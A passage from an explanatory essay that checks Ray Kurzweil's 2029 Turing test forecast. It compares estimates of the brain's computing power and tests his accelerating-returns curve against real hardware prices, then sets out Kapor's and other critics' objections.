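Kurzweil has since preferred a lower number. In the self-interview, he says he had derived about 10^14 cps in 2005 and used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 "to be conservative". However, the 2005 appendix uses only the top of that range in its projections. He reports deriving 10^14 again for the 2012 book, from newer neuroscience and his own theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In this theory, the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognizers arranged in a hierarchy, with those near the bottom detecting simple shapes and those near the top detecting qualities such as irony. His total would allow each recognizer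 about 330,000 calculations per second.

According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, the 2024 book also uses 10^14. Kurzweil's estimate has therefore fallen by a factor of 200 since 1999, but his predicted year for the Turing test has not changed.

Kurzweil gave another number in a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), where he said he had figured on needing "about a trillion calculations per second". That is 10^12, a hundredth of his written estimate. He may have misspoken, or he may have meant a trillion per dollar, since he had just been describing a chart of calculations per second per dollar.

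### The choice of unit

The amount of work in a "calculation" varies, although all these figures rely on it being fixed. *Will our children become cyborgs?*, whose writer spent much of a career making programs run faster, calls a calculation "a pretty slippery item". On an older mainframe, moving a number from memory might take one clock cycle and adding two numbers might take six, so a machine's rating in MIPS depended on the mix of instructions. Moravec counts instructions, Kurzweil counts calculations, and Carlsmith counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. These units are similar enough to compare the estimates by powers of ten, but not much more precisely.

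The brain's rating also depends on the task. Moravec rated a person at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second, for general-purpose calculation, but at 100 million MIPS for the work the brain evolved to do. The higher figure estimates the computing power a computer would need to imitate a brain.

### How much detail a simulation needs

Kurzweil argues that good software can do a brain region's work with much less computing than a count of its connections suggests. He cites a reduction of about a thousandfold in computer models of hearing. The same reduction across the whole brain would lower the estimate from 2 × 10^16 calculations per second to 2 × 10^13.

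The example shows that counting connections can overstate the computing required. But the purpose of the early stages of hearing, like those of vision, is fairly clear, and an engineer who knows the purpose can look for a shortcut. No one yet knows whether similar shortcuts exist for the regions involved in planning a conversation, because no one can specify what those regions compute.

An estimate based on counting connections could also be too low, because neurons influence each other by other routes, including chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue and direct electrical links between cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, maintain the brain and may also contribute to its performance. Carlsmith considered these mechanisms along with possible reductions in the computing needed, and found the arguments for lower estimates stronger.

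Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the options more systematically in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software closely enough for the copy to behave as the original would. The roadmap developed from a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which, according to the Alignment Forum's *Whole Brain Emulation*, included specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. These are the levels in between that matter most for the estimates:

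| Level | What the simulation tracks |
|---|---|
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | The spikes of individual neurons and the state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels of the cell membrane |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 to 9 | Also proteins, their states and their positions in the cell |
| 10 | Individual molecules |

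Kurzweil's functional simulation would belong near the top of this scale, and his 10^19 version somewhere around level 4 or 5. Simulations closer to the molecular end require rapidly increasing amounts of computing but less understanding of the brain. For example, replacing a circuit with an efficient program requires knowing what the circuit is for, which someone copying every molecule would not need to know.

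In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected that levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

They disagreed about how far the brain's large-scale behavior depends on its small-scale details. A digital computer's behavior hardly depends on such details, so one machine can imitate another's logic without tracking its electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a simulation that leaves out the small ones will be inaccurate. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open whether the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering.

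Passing the Turing test probably doesn't require emulating a brain at the lower levels. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a personalized version of the test, in which people who know the original person cannot tell the emulation's replies from that person's. But the computer in the bet only has to pass as a human, so it doesn't have to reproduce anyone's brain.

### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods:

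- **Mechanistic.** Estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. Kurzweil's count of connections is of this type. Carlsmith finds figures of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second plausible.
- **Functional.** Start from a part of the brain that existing programs can roughly match and scale up, as Moravec did. Carlsmith takes the estimates based on the visual cortex as some weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.
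- **Limit.** Use physics and the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound.
- **Communication.** Use the amount of information that travels around the brain as evidence of its computing capacity. Carlsmith discusses this only briefly and did not vet the resulting estimates.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second.

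20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second, at most

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOPs per second. That assumption is the weak point, because a system could in principle compute without erasing information. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound.

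Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPs per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. These probabilities are his personal estimates, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

Much of the disagreement among his experts was about the burden of proof. Some started with simple neuron models that had worked reasonably well and wanted evidence before adding complications, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Current data can't provide either kind of evidence, because researchers can record from only a limited number of neurons at once and can't record from all of a single neuron's synapses at the same time.

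Better recordings of the brain might not settle how much computing it does. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of their field to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor whose workings engineers fully understood. Jonas and Kording could observe and manipulate every part of the chip, but the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how it processed information.

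Carlsmith also warns that his choice of experts may have favored low estimates. Experts who were willing to discuss the question, or were recommended by other interviewees, may be more sympathetic to the idea that modest computers suffice. His range is still the best of these estimates to use, because he examined several methods and looked for objections to each. Moravec's 10^14 and both of Kurzweil's main figures, 10^14 and 10^16, fall within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, but this is only rough agreement, because the range spans a factor of 10,000.

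### What the estimates can establish

| Method | Operations per second | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, brain switching compared with circuit switching | 10^12 | Treats switching in a brain and in a circuit as equivalent |
| Moravec, retina scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | Assumes that large and small neurons do equal work |
| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10^14 | Assumes that all brain tissue computes as the retina does |
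| Kurzweil's 1999 count of connections | 2 × 10^16 | Assumes 200 transactions per second at every connection, each worth one calculation |
| Kurzweil's functional simulation, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10^16 | Needs efficient models of regions that nobody yet understands |
| Kurzweil's simulation of nonlinear behavior, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10^19 | Assumes 1,000 calculations per transaction |
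| Kurzweil's pattern recognizers, in *About The Author* | 10^14 | Depends on his own theory of the neocortex |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | Simple models of neurons may omit something important |
| Energy limit from Landauer's principle | At most about 7 × 10^21 | Assumes that every operation erases at least one bit |

If one of these figures is right, a computer of that speed is fast enough to do what a brain does, if it also has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Passing the test may take less computing, because an engineer might find a far more efficient way to hold a conversation than the brain's, and a machine in a text-only test has no body to control. Carlsmith makes the general point that it is easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

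Some machines have already reached these speeds. Kurzweil's 2024 book puts a 2023 Google Cloud system at about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is above every figure in the table except the energy limit and about 260,000 times his estimate of 10^14 for a human brain.

A computer with this much capacity still needs software before it can converse or do anything else. John McCarthy made a similar argument in the 1970s, saying that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec had good reason to think McCarthy was wrong about the hardware, because the computer in Moravec's laboratory ran at about 1 MIPS and could not do even basic stereo vision in real time. But the problem can remain unsolved even when hardware is plentiful, as a sufficiently small nervous system shows.

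The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, simulating them would take 0.3 million instructions per second (MIPS), less than his figure for the original 1984 Macintosh. His rate is probably too low here, because it applies to large groups of neurons and each of the worm's may have its own function. But even a rate a million times higher would require only 3 × 10^11 operations per second, and in 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could perform about 10^14. When Carlsmith published his review that year, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

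## Projecting the price of computing to a date

To turn an estimate of the brain's speed into a year, Kurzweil had to forecast when a computer that fast would be affordable. He chose a price of $1,000, about what a personal computer costs, and fitted a curve to the computing speed that $1,000 had bought since 1900. The curve reaches 10^16 calculations per second, his 2005 figure for the brain, around 2023. In 2023, $1,000 bought far less speed than that, and by 2025 hardware had fallen further behind the curve. This weakened the Turing test forecast less than one might expect, because a computer that takes the test can cost more than $1,000.

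### Moore's law and the technologies before it

Moore's law describes the growth in the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, that manufacturers can fit on a chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that the number was doubling every 12 months. A decade later he revised this to about 24 months, as Kurzweil recounts in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). Smaller transistors also switch faster. Kurzweil reasoned that if a chip has twice as many transistors every two years, each running twice as fast, computing power quadruples in that time, which means it doubles every year.

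He preferred to track price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. It captures improvements that a count of transistors misses, such as processors that start one instruction before finishing the last. It also reaches back to machines that had no transistors. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He divided their history into five technologies:

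1. Electromechanical calculators, like those that processed the 1890 US census.
2. Computers built from relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes.
3. Vacuum-tube computers, like the one that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election.
4. Computers built from separate transistors, which controlled the first space launches.
5. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law applies only to these.

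Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its physical limits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum, they switched to transistors, and the overall trend continued. Kurzweil calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns, in which information technologies keep improving at an increasing rate because engineers use each generation to design the next.

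He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. In an interview from about 2001, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity*, named the sixth technology as "massively parallel computing in three dimensions". He was right about the parallel part. Most AI now runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of operations at once. But these are still integrated circuits, and much of their recent improvement has come from specialization. In 2017 NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, added circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI programs use, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

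### The model

Kurzweil supports the trend with a short mathematical model. It has three variables: V, the computing speed that a unit of money buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and t, time. The version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* starts with two assumptions. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, because better computers help people design the next ones:

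V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to how much there already is, so it grows exponentially. Speed is proportional to knowledge, so it also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

But Kurzweil's 49 machines seemed to show the doubling time shrinking. To explain this he added N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumed that they also grow exponentially:

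N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is now

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

The growth is double exponential, meaning the exponent is itself an exponential function of time. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate exactly proportional to speed. Kurzweil considers stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W², where W is knowledge, but rejects it because knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, while resources are finite. He does not consider weaker feedback. If the growth rate were proportional to the square root of W, perhaps because good ideas became harder to find, knowledge would increase only with the square of time, and there would be no exponential growth for added resources to speed up.

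The second version also makes a testable prediction. Dividing dW/dt by W shows that the growth rate of price-performance equals c₁c₂N, so it should rise in proportion to spending. Quarterly spending on the AI chips tracked by Epoch AI, a research organization, rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. Their price-performance improved by an average of 49% a year over the period. Growth sped up toward the end, but by far less than the fifteenfold rise in spending. This suggests that extra spending accelerates growth less than the model assumes, though the test isn't decisive, because AI chips are only part of the computing industry and research spending can take years to produce a better chip.

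### The fitted curve

Kurzweil's projection comes from a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century data. With S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it is

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 1900 the exponent is zero, so log₁₀ S = 6 − 11 = −5. A $1,000 machine would have needed 100,000 seconds, a little more than a day, for one calculation. For 2000 the exponent is one, so log₁₀ S = 20.4 − 11 = 9.4.

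The doubling time is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, divided by the slope of the curve. The slope in any year is 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100), where 3.4 is 20.40/6.00.

| Year | log₁₀ S | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
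| 2029 | 18.1 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.85 years |

Kurzweil's verbal summary describes slightly faster growth than his formula does. He wrote in 2001 that speed per dollar was "now doubling every year", but the formula does not reach that rate until 2015.

The formula has the same shape as the model's solution, so we can work out how fast N would have to grow. The 3.4 in the formula corresponds to the growth of resources over a century, which means spending on computing would have increased only 3.4 times between 1900 and 2000, or 1.2% a year. Actual spending grew far more, from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year by the estimate in Kurzweil's appendix. The model therefore explains why a double exponential is conceivable, but it does not produce this one. The projection is better understood as a curve with three adjustable numbers, extended beyond its data.

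Those data were also less smooth than the curve. The economist William Nordhaus found that performance per dollar improved by an average of 55% a year after 1940, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. The rate was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s (a doubling time of more than 2.6 years) and around 80% from 1980 to 2001 (about 1.2 years). Kurzweil made his projection after two unusually fast decades, so some of the acceleration he saw may have been a recovery from two slow ones.

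### The changing date for a $1,000 brain

Kurzweil's writings give several dates for when $1,000 would buy computing power equivalent to a human brain. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave 2019. Two years later, his essay gave 2023 in a list of results from the formula and "around 2020" in a later passage about personal computers.

| Text | Brain estimate (cps) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2019 |
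| 2001 essay, from the formula | 2 × 10^16 | Around 2023 |
| 2001 essay, on personal computers | 2 × 10^16 | Around 2020 |
| *The Singularity*, about 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | "About twenty years" away |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10^16 | Around 2023 |
| Scientific American, 2008 | 2 × 10^16 | Around 2020 |

The curve is so steep that the formula's result changes greatly within a few years. For 2019 it gives 5.5 × 10^14 cps, one thirty-sixth of Kurzweil's original brain estimate of 2 × 10^16, and for 2020 it gives about one-eighteenth. Halving that estimate in 2005 moved the date by only about a year, from late 2023 to late 2022, so "around 2023" fits both estimates.

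The main text of the 2005 book has a more cautious projection than the appendix. AI Impacts cites a passage in which $1,000 buys about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s. The curve in the appendix reaches that level around 2026, and by 2031 it is about 65 times higher.

### Real hardware against the curve

The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, sold for about $30,000 that year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figures imply a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. The curve's value for 2023 is about 320 times higher.

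NVIDIA's B300 followed in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its peak speed as 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figure for the closely related GB300 implies a price of roughly $40,000.

A consumer product may be a fairer comparison, since Kurzweil was writing about personal computers. NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999 in January 2025. In a keynote transcribed by ChainCatcher, the company said the new series could perform 125 trillion ordinary graphics operations or 4,000 trillion AI operations per second. The AI figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros in the data.

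| Hardware | What counts as a calculation | Per second for $1,000 | Curve for that year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | 16-bit operation | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 320 times |
| B300, 2025 | 16-bit operation | 5.6 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 900 times |
| B300, 2025 | 8-bit operation | 1.1 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 450 times |
| B300, 2025 | 4-bit operation | 3.5 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 140 times |
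| RTX 5090, 2025 | 32-bit operation | 6.3 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 800 times |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | 4-bit operation, skipping zeros | 2.0 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 25 times |

The 16-bit figure for the B300 is an estimate, set at half its 8-bit speed, the usual ratio on these chips. The curve uses constant dollars, so adjusting for inflation since 2000 would reduce each shortfall by a little less than half. But the shortfalls also look smaller than they should because the prices cover only the chip or card, not the rest of the computer, and the speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach.

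Kurzweil's own data also fall below his curve. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he gave 135 billion calculations per second per dollar as the latest point on his chart, for 2023. That is 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of the curve's value and less than 1% of the brain estimate he used in 1999 and 2001. But it exceeds the 10^14 he now prefers, so by his current estimate $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, and the projected date held only because he had lowered the requirement.

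The gap opened because price-performance stopped accelerating. The next table compares measured doubling times with the curve's over the same years. It includes an earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs and AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which covered the cheapest hardware available.

| Measurement | Period | Measured doubling time | Curve's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
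| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 1.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

Rising prices account for part of the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's fastest data-center chips grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.3 years. But the chips' launch prices rose by 22.7% a year, so speed per dollar grew much more slowly.

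In his 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001. He also calculates that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as when his 2005 book came out. His curve rises about 220,000-fold over the same period, so by his own figures growth fell short of the curve by a factor of about 20.

His description of the chart has also changed. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, while double exponential growth bends upward. In 2001 he wrote that he had been surprised to find his points bending upward. In the 2024 interview he called the trend "an absolutely straight line". Steady exponential growth over more than eighty years is still remarkable, but it lacks the acceleration that produced the 2023 date.

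Growth could return to the original curve's rate, since slow periods have ended before, as in 1980. Epoch AI's data offer some support for this. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer chips. But returning to the curve's rate would only stop the gap from widening. Catching up by 2029 from the B300's 8-bit figure would require speed per dollar to increase about tenfold every year.

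### What counts as a calculation

The shortfalls in the chip table vary widely because the hardware can do arithmetic at several levels of precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits. AI programs often work with far less precise numbers. A 4-bit number, for example, has only sixteen possible values. On NVIDIA's chips, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

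A trend that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit operations counts lost precision as progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU improvement, for this. They calculate that it gives a rate of progress nearly twice the true one. The gains from shorter numbers must also run out soon, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before one bit remains.

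Epoch AI corrects for precision by multiplying the number of operations by their length in bits. Of the chips Epoch AI highlights, Google's TPU v6e scores best, at 3.6 × 10^15 bit-operations per second for $1,000. Even if each bit-operation counted as a full calculation, this would be one-fourteenth of the curve's 2025 value. The chip's price is also unusually low because Epoch AI uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners to make chips for its own use and for rental.

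Kurzweil specified a unit in 2001, but only loosely. From 2000 onward, his projection uses "neural net connection calculations", which he thought would cost at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary processor's calculations. In a neural network, a program loosely modeled on the brain, each connection multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a total. AI chips specialize in these calculations, so it is reasonable to compare their low-precision speeds with his curve. But chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Counting each connection once would halve the chips' speeds and double their shortfalls.

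If one measures ordinary calculations instead, the curve should be 100 times lower, and the RTX 5090's ordinary 32-bit speed falls short of it by a factor of 8 rather than 800. But this also delays the forecast, because $1,000 would not buy 10^16 ordinary calculations per second until late 2028. The hardware of 2025 is below the curve whichever of these units is used.

### How errors move the date

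Kurzweil has long argued that his dates do not depend much on his estimate of the brain's complexity. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than Kurzweil assumed. Kurzweil replied that an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay his dates by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

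A thousandfold error takes almost exactly ten doublings to make up, or twenty years at a constant rate of one doubling every two years. On Kurzweil's curve, each doubling takes less time than the last. The curve reaches 10^16 in late 2022 and 10^19 in mid-2031, a delay of 8.6 years.

| Error in the brain estimate | Kurzweil in 2000 | His curve | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every two years |
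|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 9 years | 9 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| Millionfold | 17 years | 16 years | 34 years | 40 years |
| Billionfold | 26 years | 24 years | 51 years | 60 years |

His answer roughly agrees with his curve, but it is reassuring only if the curve is right. At the rates researchers have measured, the same mistakes would cause delays about twice as long.

An error in the growth rate can matter as much as an error in the brain estimate. According to the formula, $1,000 bought 10^9.4 cps in 2000, which was 22 doublings short of the 10^16 cps equivalent to a brain. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would have bought a brain equivalent in 2026, so acceleration brought the date forward by only about three years. With a doubling every two years, the date would have been 2044. Growth did slow down, which was the largest risk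 to Kurzweil's projection.

The projected date depends on both the estimate of the brain's computing power and the assumed rate of growth. The curve crosses Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, between 2013 and 2026. A steady two-year doubling would take almost 27 years to cross the same range.

### Why a test does not need a $1,000 computer

Kurzweil's $1,000 mark indicates when many people could own a computer as fast as a brain. A Turing test needs only one such computer, and the rules of the bet do not limit its cost. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's speed by 2010, about a decade before personal computers.

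The language models that researchers now enter in Turing tests usually run in data centers. The judge's computer or phone only sends messages and displays replies, so its speed hardly matters. The expensive machine in the data center serves many people, each of whom needs it for only a few seconds at a time.

NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up* describes the GB200 NVL72, a single cabinet of connected processors, as capable of 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second when training AI models and 1.4 × 10^18 when running them. These speeds are 72 and 140 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 operations per second for the brain.

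The cost of borrowing such hardware for a test is also modest. Ten H100s provide about 10^16 16-bit operations per second and would have cost $300,000 in 2023, or 300 times Kurzweil's target price. If they run continuously for four years, the purchase price comes to

$300,000 ÷ (4 × 365 × 24 hours) ≈ $8.60 an hour

In one trial of the bet, the computer has to talk for six hours, which would cost about $51, not counting electricity, other equipment and the owner's profit. If matching the brain took 10^19 cps, Kurzweil's higher figure, the cost would be about $51,000. That is more than the bet's stakes, but an AI company could easily afford it.

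Missing the $1,000 mark therefore did not by itself delay the Turing test. The price of computing affects the forecast mainly through software development, since cheaper hardware lets researchers train larger models and try more ideas. Kurzweil makes this argument about neural networks with many layers in his 2024 book. Researchers had the basic idea decades earlier, but he says they could not afford enough computing to make it work well until the mid-2010s.

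## From fast enough hardware to human-like conversation

Kurzweil called software the harder problem, and in 2002 he expected most of it to come from studying the brain. Kapor doubted that a machine built this way could ever know enough about being human to fool a good judge. The conversational programs of the 2020s were developed by training on text, without brain scans, and their development has tested the reasoning of both men and some of their critics.

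### Kurzweil's plan

The plan had three stages:

1. Researchers scan the brain in fine detail, work out how each region processes information, and write programs that do the same.
2. They combine these programs into a hierarchy of self-organizing networks, which change their own connections in response to what they take in.
3. They educate the result by having it read scanned books and other printed matter.

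Kapor (2002) described the plan in *Why I Think I Will Win* to argue against it. Kurzweil (2002) added in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that each part of the system would use a different method, as he believed the parts of the brain do.

He thought the first stage was already under way. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he said in a July 2006 lecture that the spatial resolution of brain modeling and the amount of brain data were both doubling every year. One of his examples was a simulation of the cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, though a real cerebellum has about six million times as many neurons.

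To show that the brain's design was simple enough to work out, Kurzweil turned to the genome. It has about 3.2 billion letters, and because there are four kinds of letter, each takes two bits to record:

3.2 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 800 million bytes

Much of this is repetition. One sequence, Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition would leave 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up. In the 2006 lecture he estimated 30 to 100 million bytes.

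A finished brain contains far more information than that. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing where 10^14 connections lead would take about 4.6 × 10^14 bytes, roughly 600,000 times the full genome. Kurzweil rounded the ratio to a million. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram. He concluded that it specifies self-organizing processes that start with random connections, and that engineers could copy those processes.

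This is a good argument that the brain's inborn design has a short description, at least for a cell that already has the machinery to read it. But a short description can still take a long time to find. A safe's combination may have only ten digits, but a thief would still face ten billion possibilities.

Kurzweil allowed about ten years for the software. His 1999 book predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain in 2019, and that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. If brain data kept doubling every year, it would grow a thousandfold in that decade, and researchers would have fast, cheap machines to test their models on. However, the interval is only six years if measured from the 2023 hardware date his formula gives, and nineteen if measured from his 2010 date for supercomputers.

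The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil's only reason for naming a date was his "vague mantra" of exponential growth. *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) describes an exchange in which Kurzweil expected researchers to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. If they needed the full two decades, they would finish in 2030. By then the bet would have closed, and no one would have started educating the machine.

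### Kapor's objections and Kurzweil's replies

Kapor first pointed to the range of subjects a judge can ask about, including art, science, personal history, relationships and the connections between them. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought it much less likely that a machine could combine ideas as imaginatively as a person does. He suspected that people who expected this to happen soon underestimated human beings.

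His central objection was that computers do not live as humans do. A person has a body and knows how things look, sound, smell, taste and feel. These experiences are the basis of memory and identity, and people refer to them constantly when they talk. A smart judge could therefore expose a computer by asking about them. Kurzweil replied briefly that machines would have bodies too, both physical and virtual.

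Kapor also considered emotion at least as basic as thought, because feelings limit what a person can think. He pointed out that hormones regulate emotion and that scientists knew almost nothing about how the brain and hormonal system interact. Kurzweil agreed about emotion. He called responding to it the most complex thing people do and made it the main target of his plan to reverse-engineer the brain. He was less worried about hormones because they carry little information compared with nerve signals and belong to a system he considered far simpler than the brain.

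On consciousness, Kurzweil separated what a conscious being can do from whether it has an inner life. The test measures only performance, so a machine would need a working model of itself and other people, but nobody would have to settle whether it felt anything. This is his strongest reply, and it also applies to Kapor's points about bodies and emotions because the judge sees only text, though Kurzweil didn't use it there.

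Kapor also doubted that the brain is a kind of computer. Earlier scientists had compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected scientists to abandon the computer metaphor as they had that one. He called the idea that information processing accounts for everything the mind does "an assumption, not a result." Kurzweil answered that the brain uses digitally controlled analog methods, which digital machines can imitate, and that the size of the nervous system is enough to explain the subtlety of human behavior.

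Kapor and Kurzweil agreed that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had failed. These systems attracted heavy investment in the 1980s, followed by a bust, and Kapor took them as a warning about overconfidence. Kurzweil thought they had failed because human intelligence depends mainly on recognizing patterns rather than following rules.

The objection that Kurzweil found most compelling concerned tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning only adds to it. Since nobody writes most of this knowledge down, a machine could scan a whole library and still not acquire it. A judge would easily identify such a machine by the obvious gaps in its knowledge, despite its enormous recall.

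Kurzweil conceded that most experience doesn't come from books. He expected machines with bodies to gain the rest by dealing with people directly and by observing vast amounts of human interaction over the web. He thought a machine would need to exceed human intelligence to pass for human, because it would also have to defend an invented life story. He was still betting that a machine would pass.

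He ended with the pace of progress. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, he wrote, the next thirty years will bring as much as 140 years at the rate of 2002. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 140 years

The total is about 100 years with smooth growth, or 70 if each decade is counted at its starting rate. Even the lowest figure is a lot of progress, but none of them is evidence that 70 or 140 years' worth would be enough.

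### The complexity brake

The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, responded to McDermott and Kurzweil in the same journal. Proulx (2007) summarized Goertzel's article.

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in more detail against Kurzweil's schedule in *MIT Technology Review*. They disputed his date of 2045 for the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would far surpass human intelligence. If they were right that 2045 was too early for human-level AI, then 2029 was also too early.

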